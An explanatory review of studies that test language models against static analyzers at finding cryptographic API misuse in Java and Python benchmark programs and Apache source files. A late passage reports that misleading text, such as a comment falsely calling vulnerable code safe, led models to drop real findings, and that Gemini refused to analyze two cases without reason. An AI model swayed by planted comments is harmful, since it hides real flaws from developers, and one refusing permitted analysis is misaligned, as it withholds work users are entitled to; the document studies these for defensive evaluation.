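The OWASP Benchmark, from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, contains 2,740 Java programs that cover many kinds of web vulnerability, and 975 of them concern weak ciphers, hashes or random numbers.

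The balance between misuses and safe programs differs greatly among the three sets. These are the numbers that one of the studies, by Masood and Vargas Martin, used:

| Test set | Misuses | Safe programs | Share of misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoAPI-Bench | 144 | 37 | 80% |
| MASC (selection) | 29 | 1 | 97% |
| OWASP Benchmark (cryptographic part) | 477 | 498 | 49% |

All three sets are in Java. For Python, Cho and colleagues used a separate set called PyCryptoBench.

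### ChatGPT and CryptoGuard by type of misuse

Firouzi, Ghafari and Ebrahimi (2024), in *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection*, gave 171 programs from CryptoAPI-Bench to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that then powered ChatGPT. Their first prompt asked the model to assess the code's security and identify any vulnerabilities. Because the answers varied, they submitted each program three times and combined the results. They later repeated the test with more detailed prompts. They used published results for CryptoGuard.

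| F1 score (%) | CryptoGuard | ChatGPT, simple prompt | ChatGPT, revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ciphers | 92 | 80 | 98 |
| ECB mode | 92 | 92 | 97 |
| Predictable keys | 77 | 92 | 95 |
| Static salts | 86 | 89 | 92 |
| Low iteration counts | 77 | 59 | 85 |
| Weak randomness | 83 | 89 | 95 |
| Predictable passwords | 88 | 82 | 86 |
| Static IVs | 88 | 94 | 96 |
| Predictable keystore passwords | 94 | 93 | 97 |
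| TLS problems | 96 | 82 | 96 |
| Short RSA keys | 80 | 91 | 97 |
| Weak hashes | 92 | 93 | 98 |

ChatGPT averaged 86% with the simple prompt, and CryptoGuard averaged 87%. Some of the differences between categories are based on very few programs, such as the six in the RSA category.

ChatGPT's weakest category was low iteration counts, where fewer than half of its alarms were correct. It could usually find the count, even when the program passed it from one function to another, but it often misjudged whether the count was too low. In one answer it correctly read a count of 1,020 and then described it as less than 1,000. It also failed to recognize the weak ciphers IDEA and Blowfish.

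The branch cases caused the most false alarms. The benchmark has 20 of them, all safe, but ChatGPT flagged them in 54 of 60 answers.

Firouzi and colleagues then wrote new prompts for each category of misuse. They told the model to act as a cryptography expert, listed practices to treat as insecure, and broke each rule into simpler parts. They also included example code and instructions to work through calculations and conditions. False alarms on the branch cases fell from 54 to 19, and the average F1 score rose to 94.6%. With the new prompts, ChatGPT beat CryptoGuard in ten categories, tied in one and trailed slightly in one.

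This comparison probably overstates ChatGPT's performance. The researchers wrote the new prompts after studying its mistakes on these programs, then measured the improvement on the same programs. If each program received only the prompt for its own category, the prompt also revealed what kind of flaw to look for. A developer checking unfamiliar code would not have that hint. As a partial check, the researchers tried the prompts on 34 new programs from CamBench, chosen from the areas where ChatGPT had been weak, and obtained an F1 score above 90%. The improvement therefore seems partly real, but 34 programs are too few to tell how much of it would carry over to other code.

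The group also looked for misuses that CryptoAPI-Bench leaves out and tested ChatGPT on 24 code samples from the programming forum Stack Overflow. ChatGPT correctly identified ECB as Java's default when a program specifies no mode. It flagged a salt size of 4 as too small, but with the simple prompt it missed the same value when the code computed it as `keysize/64` with a key size of 256. It also recommended some weak practices, including PKCS#1 v1.5, an old RSA padding scheme that is vulnerable to chosen-ciphertext attacks. In these attacks, an attacker learns about a message by submitting altered ciphertexts and watching how the program responds.

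### Why GPT-4o-mini led on one benchmark and trailed on another

In *Beyond Static Tools*, Masood and Vargas Martin (2024) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in July 2024, against three analyzers. GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 score on CryptoAPI-Bench but scored far below CryptoGuard on the OWASP Benchmark. The bottom row of this table adds a hypothetical detector that flags every program.

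| Detector | CryptoAPI-Bench: misuses found | Safe programs cleared | F1 | OWASP: misuses found | Safe programs cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 141 of 144 | 0 of 37 | 87.6% | 477 of 477 | 0 of 498 | 65.7% |
| CryptoGuard | 120 of 144 | 18 of 37 | 84.8% | 437 of 477 | 471 of 498 | 92.9% |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 113 of 144 | 9 of 37 | 79.3% | 259 of 477 | 298 of 498 | 55.3% |
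| Snyk Code | 93 of 144 | 7 of 37 | 69.7% | 477 of 477 | 0 of 498 | 65.7% |
| Flags everything | 144 of 144 | 0 of 37 | 88.6% | 477 of 477 | 0 of 498 | 65.7% |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged every safe program in both CryptoAPI-Bench and the OWASP Benchmark. It labeled only three CryptoAPI-Bench programs safe, and all three contained misuses. A detector that flags every program would have done better on CryptoAPI-Bench and equally well on the OWASP Benchmark.

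Masood and Vargas Martin give two reasons for the poor OWASP result. The first is that GPT-4o-mini often suggested better practices for code that had no flaw, then labelled the program a misuse on that basis. The prompt may have encouraged this by defining misuses as "deviations from best practices" that an attacker could exploit, since almost any program deviates from best practice somewhere.

Their second reason is that the OWASP programs are longer and gave the model more to comment on. But GPT-4o-mini also flagged every safe program in CryptoAPI-Bench, where the programs are shorter. The different shares of unsafe programs in the two benchmarks are enough to explain the gap, since flagging everything gives a precision of 80% on CryptoAPI-Bench but only 49% on the OWASP Benchmark.

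The MASC result has a similar problem. GPT-4o-mini flagged all 29 misuses and the only safe program, so its F1 score of 98.3% is what any detector would get by flagging everything. Some of its answers do show that it understood the code, such as its explanation that `"AES".replace("A", "D")` produces "DES". But a test with one safe program cannot measure how often the model raises false alarms, and the researchers did not run the analyzers on these 30 programs.

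Masood and Vargas Martin extended the study in *Beyond Rules* (2025), adding Llama 3.0 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested these two models and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 30 randomly selected programs from CryptoAPI-Bench and 30 from the OWASP Benchmark. Llama and Claude classified none of the 25 safe programs in the two samples as safe. Gemini classified 6 of them as safe, but missed 3 of the 23 misuses in the CryptoAPI-Bench sample.

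The extended study ranks Claude first on CryptoAPI-Bench by the F2 score, which gives recall more weight than precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Claude reached an F2 score of 94.3% by flagging all 30 programs in its sample. F2 favors recall, which makes sense in security, where a missed flaw can do far more harm than an unnecessary review. But on a test set made up mostly of misuses, F2 rewards flagging everything even more than F1 does.

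GPT-4o-mini was also slow. It took 71 minutes for the OWASP programs, compared with 11 minutes for CryptoGuard and 52 seconds for Snyk Code.

### The quality of the models' advice

A detector is more useful if its report helps the programmer repair the code. Masood and Vargas Martin scored a model's answer as "actionable" if it contained at least one of the words "never", "need", "should", "not", "forbidden", "must" or "shall". They scored it as "specific" if it included a link or an entry from CWE, a public list of software weakness types. In the 2025 version, an answer with corrected code also counted as specific.

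By these measures, 83% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were actionable on the OWASP Benchmark, 61% on CryptoAPI-Bench and 63% on MASC, but none were specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave specific answers for 43% of its OWASP sample and 47% of the MASC programs, but only 7% of its CryptoAPI-Bench sample.

The keyword test is a poor measure of whether advice is useful. One answer passed because it said the code "does not represent a proper way" to choose an algorithm, which gives the programmer little guidance on what to do instead. Another answer, reproduced in the 2024 paper, correctly recommended replacing DES with AES and ECB with a secure mode such as GCM, but it contains none of the seven words. The OWASP figure also includes advice about safe programs, which make up half the set and needed no repair.

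### How a second look reduced false alarms

Xia, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Automatic Cryptographic API Misuse Detection in the Era of LLMs*, looked for ways to make the models more reliable. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two open models for code, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Their method had three steps:

1. They wrote two kinds of prompt. An open-ended prompt let the model look for any misuse, while a category-guided prompt listed the types it should look for.
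2. They put the same question to the model five times for each program, since one answer might miss a flaw that another finds.
3. In some runs they added a validation pass, in which the model received the code again together with its earlier answers and had to reject its own mistakes.

Two of the researchers then judged the reports independently. They counted an alarm as correct only if it identified the cause of the labelled misuse. This is stricter than checking a yes-or-no answer, which a model can get right even if it names the wrong flaw.

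The results on CryptoAPI-Bench varied widely with the setup:

| Model | Precision with neither aid | With categories | With validation | With both | Recall with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Gemini | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| CodeLlama | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

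GPT-4 was the more capable model but started well below GPT-3.5. According to Xia and colleagues, this was because GPT-3.5 mostly checked the arguments of cryptographic calls, where CryptoAPI-Bench puts many of its flaws, while GPT-4 also guessed at the code's purpose. When a program used the outdated hash function MD2, GPT-3.5 reported only the weak function. GPT-4 treated the program as password hashing and reported a missing salt, although nothing in the code involved passwords.

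The recall figures imply that 153 of the 184 programs contain a labelled misuse. With neither aid, GPT-4 named the right flaw in 83 of those 153, raised no alarm in 4, and raised an alarm but named the wrong flaw in the remaining 66. Xia and colleagues count such an alarm as a false positive, not a false negative.

Their recall therefore cannot be TP / (TP + FN), the usual formula. They divide by all labelled misuses instead:

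| GPT-4 | TP / all labelled misuses (published) | TP / (TP + FN) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 83 / 153 = 54% | 83 / 87 = 95% |
| Both aids | 137 / 153 = 90% | 137 / 146 = 94% |

The published version is the better measure here because the usual formula would make GPT-4's recall seem to fall slightly with the two aids, even though it correctly identified 54 more misuses.

Category-guided prompts helped by narrowing the search. Without them, GPT-4 flagged a program for not specifying secure padding for RC4, a cipher that needs no padding, and Gemini recommended protecting an RSA public key as if it were secret. Part of the improvement may be specific to the benchmark, which gives no credit for finding flaws outside its categories.

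The validation pass corrected other errors. In one program, a variable named `DEFAULT_CRYPTO` contained the text "RC4". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 first reported the text as a hardcoded key, then classified it correctly as an algorithm name during validation. The pass can also discard real findings. With open-ended prompts, DeepSeek-Coder raised no alarm for 6 misuses before validation and for 20 after it.

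All five models did well on MASC's rewritten code. On 37 MASC programs, the popular open-source analyzer SpotBugs found 22 misuses, CryptoGuard 11 and CogniCrypt 9. GPT-4 even recognized a certificate check whose condition was written so that it would almost never reject anything. These results are stronger evidence than GPT-4o-mini's, because the models had to name the right flaw. But Ami and colleagues designed MASC to expose weaknesses in analyzers, and none of the three studies used a set designed to do the same for language models.

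Even with both aids, GPT-4 correctly judged only 17 of the 31 safe programs to be safe. In the invented codebase with 20 misuses and 980 safe calls, a detector with these error rates would raise 18 correct alarms and about 440 false ones, a precision of 4%. Real code should cause fewer false alarms, since many of the benchmark's safe programs were designed to trick detectors, and GPT-4 raised fewer false alarms on source files from Apache projects.

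### Defects in the benchmarks

The three studies give different sizes for CryptoAPI-Bench, with Firouzi and colleagues counting 171 programs, Masood and Vargas Martin 182, and Xia and colleagues 184. Masood and Vargas Martin also found that two labeled programs were missing from the collection and that some programs had no label.

Many of the programs have names that hint at the answer, such as `StaticSaltsABSCase1`, and language models read these names. ChatGPT commented that a program called `EcbInSymmCryptoCorrected` used CBC, and that its name could cause confusion. The word "Corrected" in that name also suggests that the code is safe. Some names are misleading, such as `BrokenCryptoABPSCase4` for the safe program that replaces RC2 with AES, which may push a model toward a false alarm. The net effect of the names on the scores is unknown. Masood and Vargas Martin planned to repeat their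 test with neutral names, which would measure this effect. The OWASP Benchmark already uses neutral names, such as `BenchmarkTest00205`.

Some labels follow outdated standards. CryptoAPI-Bench still uses the old minimum of 1,000 iterations for password-based encryption, so a model that applied the newer standard would lose points. When ChatGPT called 1,020 iterations too few, its arithmetic was wrong but its conclusion agreed with current advice. The OWASP Benchmark had a plainer error. Ami and colleagues report that until March 2020 it counted AES in ECB mode as secure.

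Many programs also contain flaws the benchmark's developers did not intend. The reports that Xia and colleagues examined suggested that 112 of the 184 programs might have more than one problem. The researchers confirmed unplanned misuses in 26 of these, such as keys that were too short. Another 15 did something impractical, such as loading a keystore directly from a web address, and 7 had unfinished code. One program for testing weak ciphers selects `DES/ECB/PKCS5Padding`, which combines a weak cipher with an unsafe mode. A detector that reports only the unsafe mode identifies a real flaw but misses the labelled one.

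Ohlmer and colleagues found that programs labelled safe can have flaws, so some of GPT-4o-mini's 37 false alarms on CryptoAPI-Bench may have been justified. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain its poor OWASP result, where it flagged 498 programs labelled safe, only 27 of which CryptoGuard also flagged.

The models may also have seen the benchmarks during training, since the programs and their labels are public. All three groups consider this unlikely to have affected their results. Firouzi and colleagues, and Masood and Vargas Martin, point to the models' many errors. Xia and colleagues add that the labels are in separate files and that only 0.3% of the answers on CryptoAPI-Bench repeated a label's wording exactly. These arguments make word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model could have learned from a published discussion of a program without repeating its label, and errors on some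 programs do not rule out having memorized others. The risk is greater for newer models, because the studies have since published some of the programs with the correct answers.

### Newer models

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested a 2025 or 2026 model, working alone, on the cryptographic programs in these three sets. When they reviewed earlier research in April 2026, Andersson and Monperrus still cited the same three groups for comparisons between language models and analyzers. They summarized the results as broader coverage with more false positives.

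*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of newer models. It ran CodeQL on the OWASP Benchmark and used ten models to decide which of CodeQL's alarms were real. For each alarm, the models received the surrounding code, the data's path through the program, and guidance on the type of flaw. Grok 4 reached an F1 score of 0.912 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.910.

These scores are not comparable with GPT-4o-mini's 65.7%, because the models in *ZeroFalse* judged only code that CodeQL had already flagged, and most of the flaw types were unrelated to cryptography. The study still shows that a high benchmark score may not carry over to real software. On CodeQL alarms from seven open-source projects, GPT-5 scored 0.955, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 0.372.

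## Language models tested on source files from real projects

Xia and colleagues also tested their five models on ApacheCryptoAPI-Bench, a collection of source files from Apache projects with 53 labelled misuses. GPT-4 did best. With a list of misuse categories in the prompt and a validation pass afterwards, it found 45 of the misuses, missed 8 and raised 3 false alarms:

- Precision = 45 / (45 + 3) = 94%
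- Recall = 45 / (45 + 8) = 85%
- F1 = 2 × 0.94 × 0.85 / (0.94 + 0.85) = 89%

On the short programs of CryptoAPI-Bench, the same setup had a precision of 87% and a recall of 90%. The other models were also all more precise on the Apache files than on these programs, and all but CodeLlama found a smaller share of the misuses. Real files contain fewer deliberate traps but much more code unrelated to the flaw.

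Because the test is small, finding 45 of 53 misuses is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 73% to 92%, and 45 correct alarms out of 48 are consistent with a true precision from about 83% to 98%. The share of safe calls that GPT-4 wrongly flagged cannot be calculated, because the experiment had no fixed set of safe calls. The 94% precision therefore applies to files chosen for their cryptographic code, and it could be much lower in a codebase where misuses are rare.

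### What the validation pass gained and lost

These are the results on the Apache files with the category list, before and after the validation pass:

| Model | Misuses found | False alarms | Precision | Recall after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41 → 41 | 5 → 4 | 89% → 91% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 48 → 45 | 14 → 3 | 77% → 94% | 85% |
| Gemini | 35 → 34 | 19 → 9 | 65% → 79% | 64% |
| CodeLlama | 38 → 38 | 32 → 13 | 54% → 75% | 72% |
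| DeepSeek-Coder | 39 → 37 | 31 → 7 | 56% → 84% | 70% |

Across the five models, the pass removed 65 of 101 false alarms and only 6 of 201 correct findings. GPT-4 lost 3 correct findings, the most of any model.

The value of the pass depends on how much code a developer has to check. It would reduce the number of reports a GPT-4 user has to read from 62 to 48, and the number of misuses found from 48 to 45. In a security review of a few files, the 14 extra reports are worth reading to find three more misuses. In a large codebase with few misuses, the pass would save far more work.

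### What CryptoGuard found and the models missed

The study's online appendix, CryptoGPT's *SAT Comparison*, compares the models with CryptoGuard on the Apache files. The five models together found 17 misuses that CryptoGuard missed, and CryptoGuard found 5 that none of the models did.

Two of CryptoGuard's five cases involved long chains of function calls in large files, which the models handled inconsistently. The other three were connections over plain HTTP, which not all the models classified as misuse. Those that did not may have been right, since Chen and colleagues found that some HTTP connections in Android apps never leave the device.

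The researchers describe the models' 17 findings in less detail, but gaps in the analyzers' rules explain many of them. Xia and colleagues report that even the best analyzers missed 12 of the labelled misuses, mainly because of such gaps. CryptoGuard, for example, has no rules about message authentication codes, which are checksums that only someone with the key can compute. It also flags the weak cipher "RC4" but misses it under its other name, "ARCFOUR". GPT-4 also reported 5 unlabelled misuses outside the analyzers' categories. Those 12 and 5 may make up the 17, although the researchers do not say so.

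The comparison of 17 with 5 favors the models because it sets the combined findings of five models against those of one analyzer. Only GPT-4 by itself found more of the labelled misuses than the analyzers generally did. The analyzers' weakness was precision, which was only 52% for CogniCrypt. GPT-4 was right in 88% of its judgments, about a fifth better than the best analyzer.

As with CryptoAPI-Bench, the labels largely follow the kinds of misuse that the analyzers' rules cover, which probably works in the analyzers' favor.

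### Where reading the context helped

One of the misuses that the analyzers missed is in Apache DeltaSpike, a library of extensions for Java applications. In shortened form:

```java
SecretKeySpec getSecretKeySpec(String password) {
    byte[] pwdHash = secureHash(password);
    byte[] key = Arrays.copyOf(pwdHash, 16);
    return new SecretKeySpec(key, "AES");
}

byte[] secureHash(String value) {
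    // hashes the text once
    return MessageDigest.getInstance(HASH_ALGORITHM)
        .digest(value.getBytes(UTF_8));
}
```

DeltaSpike's code turns a password into an AES key with a single hash computation, so an attacker can test guesses very quickly. An analyzer normally checks the iteration count by reading the number passed to Java's standard key-derivation function. DeltaSpike never calls that function, so all three analyzers missed the flaw. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognized that the code was a homemade key derivation with an iteration count of one.

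Apache Druid, a database, assembles the name of its cipher from parts:

```java
this.name = name == null ? "AES" : name;
this.mode = mode == null ? "CBC" : mode;
this.pad  = pad  == null ? "PKCS5Padding" : pad;
this.string = StringUtils.format("%s/%s/%s", this.name, this.mode, this.pad);
```

If the caller specifies nothing, the result is `AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding`. The analyzers had trouble combining the three constants, none of which is a complete cipher setting. A language model can do this easily because it only has to fill in a template. The same ability explains the models' success on MASC's rewritten programs, where CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt missed most of the misuses. In one of those programs, a key generator uses DES, and the cipher gets its algorithm by calling `keygen.getAlgorithm()`, so the name "DES" never appears in the cipher call.

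It is less clear whether Druid's setting is a misuse. CBC does not detect changes to the ciphertext, and if a program reveals whether the padding was valid, an attacker may be able to decrypt messages by submitting altered ones. But in CryptoAPI-Bench, the same setting is the safe replacement for RC2. A detector cannot match both judgments without information about how the program handles altered messages.

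The models also did better at recognizing harmless code. CryptoGuard and SpotBugs each wrongly reported 14 uses of `java.util.Random` that had no security purpose. These two invented lines show the difference:

```java
Thread.sleep(1000 + random.nextInt(500));            // wait before retrying
String token = Long.toHexString(random.nextLong());  // login token
```

A rule that forbids `Random` flags a line that uses it to generate a delay as well as one that uses it to generate a login token. An attacker gains little from predicting the delay but could use a predicted token to log in as someone else. In the Apache files, GPT-4 and Gemini dismissed the harmless cases and still reported weak randomness where security depended on it.

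GPT-4 made a similar but less certain judgment about Apache ManifoldCF, which copies content into search engines. All the analyzers flagged a function there that uses SHA-1, an outdated hash. GPT-4 treated this use as acceptable because, according to its explanation, the program needed the hash only for purposes such as identifiers and checksums. Xia and colleagues count this as a success. However, the error message in the same function reads "Couldn't encrypt", which suggests a different purpose, so a reviewer would need to check the code that calls the function before accepting GPT-4's explanation.

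### False beliefs, misread code and invented findings

Xia and colleagues examined what caused the false alarms that remained in the models' best setup. Mistakes about cryptography caused 96 of them (41.3%), and mistakes in interpreting the code caused 55.2%. The remaining 3.4% included invented findings and other nonsensical output.

All five models objected to this standard way of creating a key in Java:

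```java
KeyGenerator keyGen = KeyGenerator.getInstance("AES");
SecretKey key = keyGen.generateKey();
```

The models wrongly flagged `KeyGenerator` as using an insecure random generator by default. Four of them also flagged AES with a 128-bit key as too weak, and some flagged SHA-256, a hash function considered secure. The GPT models made fewer such mistakes than the others.

Xia and colleagues suspect that the models learned these errors from poor examples in their training data. Different models make the same errors, so a majority vote among them would not reliably remove the resulting false alarms. These errors also matter for ordinary software, where calls to `KeyGenerator` and 128-bit keys are common.

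Most of the misread code involved programs that replace an unsafe choice with a safe one:

| Mistake | Share of alarms from misread code |
|---|---|
| Ignoring that the program takes a safe path | 63.1% |
| Overlooking a secure operation | 15.0% |
| Recommending protection that the code does not need | 11.8% |
| Suspecting a function whose code is in another file | 7.1% |
| Mistaking an ordinary variable for a secret | 2.4% |

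Most of the first row comes from one family of test programs in CryptoAPI-Bench, including the one that selects RC2 and then switches to AES. In several of these cases, GPT and Gemini models followed the switch correctly but still advised deleting the first, unused choice. This is reasonable advice for tidying the code, but it does not identify a misuse.

These percentages apply more to short test programs than to real files. They imply about 232 false alarms in total, but the five models raised only 36 on the Apache files in the same setup. Real programs sometimes replace unsafe values before using them, as Apache Jackrabbit Oak does with its iteration count, but probably much less often than the programs in a benchmark designed to test for this.

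Invented findings were rare overall but more of a problem in large files, where the validation pass sometimes failed to remove them. Gemini, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama produced nonsensical reports for these files. Gemini also refused to analyze two cases and gave no reason.

### The hardcoded key that GPT-4 excused

Some of the context that helps a model dismiss a false alarm can also persuade it to dismiss a real one. This code, in shortened form, is from Apache Meecrowave, a small Java server:

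```java
transformers.put("Static3DES", new ValueTransformer() {
    // compatibility with tomee
    private final SecretKeySpec key =
        new SecretKeySpec(/* hardcoded bytes */, "DESede");
```

"DESede" is Java's name for triple DES, an outdated cipher. GPT-4 first reported both the cipher and the hardcoded key. During validation, it withdrew both reports because, according to the comment, the code was there for compatibility with TomEE, another Apache server. If the benchmark labels both as misuses, this file accounts for two of the three correct findings that GPT-4 lost.

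Xia and colleagues read TomEE's source code, confirmed that the Meecrowave code was intentional and judged GPT-4's interpretation reasonable. Meecrowave's developers cannot switch to a new key if they have to read values that TomEE encrypted with the old one, so a warning to generate a random key would not help them much.

Compatibility explains why the key is there, but the key is still public, so anyone who obtains an encrypted value can decrypt it. This is harmless if the encryption is only meant to stop people from reading a value at a glance and something else, such as file permissions, protects it. It is dangerous if users think the encryption keeps their passwords secret. GPT-4 was given only one class, which was not enough to determine which was the case.

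The evidence is also weaker than in the `Random` example, where the code itself shows that the number only sets a delay. In Meecrowave, GPT-4 relied on a programmer's comment describing the code. Such a comment can point the model to something it can check, in this case TomEE's source, but the model should not dismiss the alarm based on the comment without checking it.

Newer models are also sensitive to what people write about code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on general vulnerabilities. They kept each piece of code the same and changed only the accompanying text, in three ways:

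- The author was a senior security engineer or a newly hired junior developer.
- The task emphasized the benefit of recognizing safe code or the danger of missing a flaw.
- An earlier automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".

They also tried a second wording of each. All the models changed some of their verdicts. The description of the task had the largest effect. On C and C++ code, recall fell by 25 percentage points on average when a model was told that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays. An earlier "SAFE" verdict lowered Claude's recall by 12 points but had almost no effect on GPT-5.2. Author descriptions had little overall effect on the commercial models.

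A model may be right to change its verdict, since a junior developer's code may deserve a closer look and an earlier alarm is real information. Shahriar and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their 435 repaired versions. If the context made a model examine code more carefully, it should find more flaws without raising more alarms on the repaired code. Instead, alarms on the vulnerable and repaired versions rose by almost exactly the same amount. Precision stayed around 50%, which random guessing would achieve on a set that is half vulnerable, so the models raised more alarms but were no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

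The researchers examined nine functions that GPT-5.2 had newly and correctly called vulnerable. It had named the actual flaw in only two. This supports Xia and colleagues' decision to count an alarm as correct only if it identifies the cause.

The results also raise the question of whether the model's earlier verdicts and the wording of the request influence the outcome of a validation pass. Shahriar and colleagues did not test how a model responds to its own reports. The pass clearly helped on the Apache files, but some of the improvement may come from the model being more reluctant to report misuse.

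Their study did not test the effect of comments in the code, and other evidence on this is mixed. Shahriar and colleagues cite other 2026 research that found leading models resistant to misleading comments. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) tested vulnerable code with a comment falsely describing it as safe. A scanner running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra dropped the real finding in one of three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a 2026 model can still make the mistake.

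A detector could avoid much of this risk by keeping excused findings in its report, along with the reason for each excuse. For Meecrowave, it could report that the key is public and, according to the comment, used for compatibility. A developer who knows how TomEE uses the key could then quickly decide whether the excuse is valid.

### Longer files

The models' accuracy fell sharply as file size increased. In files of up to 5 kilobytes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found every labelled misuse. At 20 kilobytes, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 47% and GPT-4's was 67%. The whole benchmark contains only 53 misuses, so the figures for any one file size may be based on only a few cases.

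Part of the problem was the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The CryptoGPT site lists windows of 16,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder and 128,000 for GPT-4. Models with the smaller window often returned nothing for programs of more than 10,000 tokens. For example, GPT-3.5 gave no analysis of a ManifoldCF class of about 12,000 tokens in two of five attempts.

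GPT-4 missed flaws in files that fit easily within its context window, so the window's size cannot explain the model's decline. A 20-kilobyte file is very roughly 5,000 to 7,000 tokens, a small fraction of what GPT-4 could accept.

*If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024) found the same weakness for other kinds of flaws. It asked models to name the exact line that contained a vulnerability, and accuracy fell below 5% for programs of more than 300 lines. This is harder than naming a misuse anywhere in a file.

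*Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on more than 750 vulnerable files and their repaired versions. The flaws were common in web software, such as SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query. To separate the effect of a flaw's position from that of the code itself, the researchers moved the same vulnerable lines to different places in files of different sizes. The models were significantly more likely to miss flaws near the end of large files.

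Splitting the files into smaller pieces raised recall by more than 37% on average. But splitting can separate a cryptographic call from the function that supplies its key or iteration count, so the pieces have to keep related code together, which is harder than cutting a file every few hundred lines.

### From single files to whole repositories

The empty answers at 10,000 tokens were due to the limits of particular models from 2023. Current models accept far longer inputs, and agents can open files, search for callers and follow a value across a project. These abilities should reduce the false alarms that arose because a function's code was in another file. With them, GPT-4 could also have looked up how TomEE used the hardcoded key.

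Newer models have found flaws in very large programs. Shahriar and colleagues cite the 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser, 14 of them high-severity. For cryptographic code, *CryptoScope* (2025) describes a tool that guides a language model step by step through the code's parameters and logic. The tool found 9 previously unknown flaws in 20 open-source projects.

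These discoveries show that the models can find flaws in real projects, but not how many they miss. Nobody appears to have repeated the Apache test with a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how much the 85% recall has improved or whether the decline with file length remains.

A scan of a whole repository can also miss flaws because of the software around the model, which selects the files to read, divides them and filters the findings. When Xia and colleagues scanned popular repositories, they first selected the files involving cryptography and gave only those to GPT-4, so it could not find a misuse in a file that this step left out.

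Evron examined 12 open-source scanners, two of which he helps maintain, and identified 13 ways they could miss a vulnerability before or after the model processed the code. Some scanners skipped file types they did not recognize, stopped at a size limit or reused an old result after the code changed. Others treated a badly formatted answer from the model as "no vulnerability". In one test, six scanners dropped the same vulnerable file before its code reached their models, and five of them did not note this in their reports.

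An empty report from such a scanner may mean that the code is safe, that the model missed a flaw, or that the model never read the flawed code. According to Evron, published evaluations of these scanners measure precision and cost but not the recall lost to unread code. A fair test on whole repositories would therefore have to record which files the model read as well as which misuses it reported.

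## Detectors that combine program analysis with a language model

A language model can judge whether a key is safe only if its input includes the code that the key comes from. That code may be in another function or file, but a model given all the code at once is more likely to miss a flaw. Combined detectors therefore use program analysis to find the cryptographic calls and trace where their keys, salts and settings come from, and then use a language model to judge whether the use is safe.

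Combined detectors have clearly outperformed older rule-based analyzers on benchmarks, but there is much less evidence that the program analysis is the reason. Results also depend on how the work is divided between the analyzer and the model. In one test, a model that could dismiss an analyzer's alarms dismissed most of the real cryptographic flaws.

### How CRYPTBARA checks a short program

Cho and colleagues built CRYPTBARA for Python. This program, adapted from their paper, has flaws in several functions:

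```python
SALT = b"12345678"

def derive_key(password):
    return hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password, SALT, 1000)

def encrypt_data(key, text):
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)
    return cipher.encrypt(text)

def handle_request():
    key = derive_key(b"secret")
    padded = b"Encrypt me".ljust(16, b"\x00")
    return encrypt_data(key, padded)
```

The salt is fixed, `derive_key` uses only 1,000 iterations, and `encrypt_data` selects ECB mode. The password is also hardcoded. CRYPTBARA checks the program in four steps:

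1. It searches for 204 cryptographic classes and functions, which Cho and colleagues collected by hand from popular Python libraries. Here it finds the key derivation, the creation of the cipher and the encryption.
2. It extracts six kinds of facts, called dependencies, about these calls.
3. It puts the code, the dependencies and 11 rules into a prompt for GPT-4o-mini.
4. It sends the same prompt five times and accepts the majority verdict.

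For this program, the dependencies include the following:

| Dependency | Example |
|---|---|
| Object that performs the operation | `cipher` comes from `AES.new` with ECB mode |
| Use of the result | `encrypt_data` returns the ciphertext immediately |
| Direct callers | `handle_request` calls `derive_key` and `encrypt_data` |
| Origin of parameters | `key` comes from `derive_key`, which computes it from the password |
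| Constants | The password, the salt and the message are fixed |
| Call chain | `handle_request` → `encrypt_data` → `AES.new` |

CRYPTBARA traces objects and parameters backward, much as CryptoGuard does. It follows results forward by only one step, which keeps distant and probably irrelevant code out of the prompt.

The 11 rules cover weak algorithms and modes, predictable keys and random values, fixed IVs and salts, low iteration counts, and encryption that does not detect tampering. The prompt includes a warning that the code may contain no misuse and an instruction to consider only misuses the rules cover. A correct answer for this program would report the salt, the iteration count, ECB mode, and the predictable key.

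The vote corrects occasional errors. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being right, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But all five answers come from the same model, so if it learned something false about cryptography, the error would probably appear in most of them.

The model may also depart from the rules. Rule 10 allows 100,000 iterations, but CRYPTBARA flagged a real program that used exactly that number. The alarm was still reasonable, because current OWASP guidance recommends 600,000 for this function.

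### Results on PyCryptoBench and on real files

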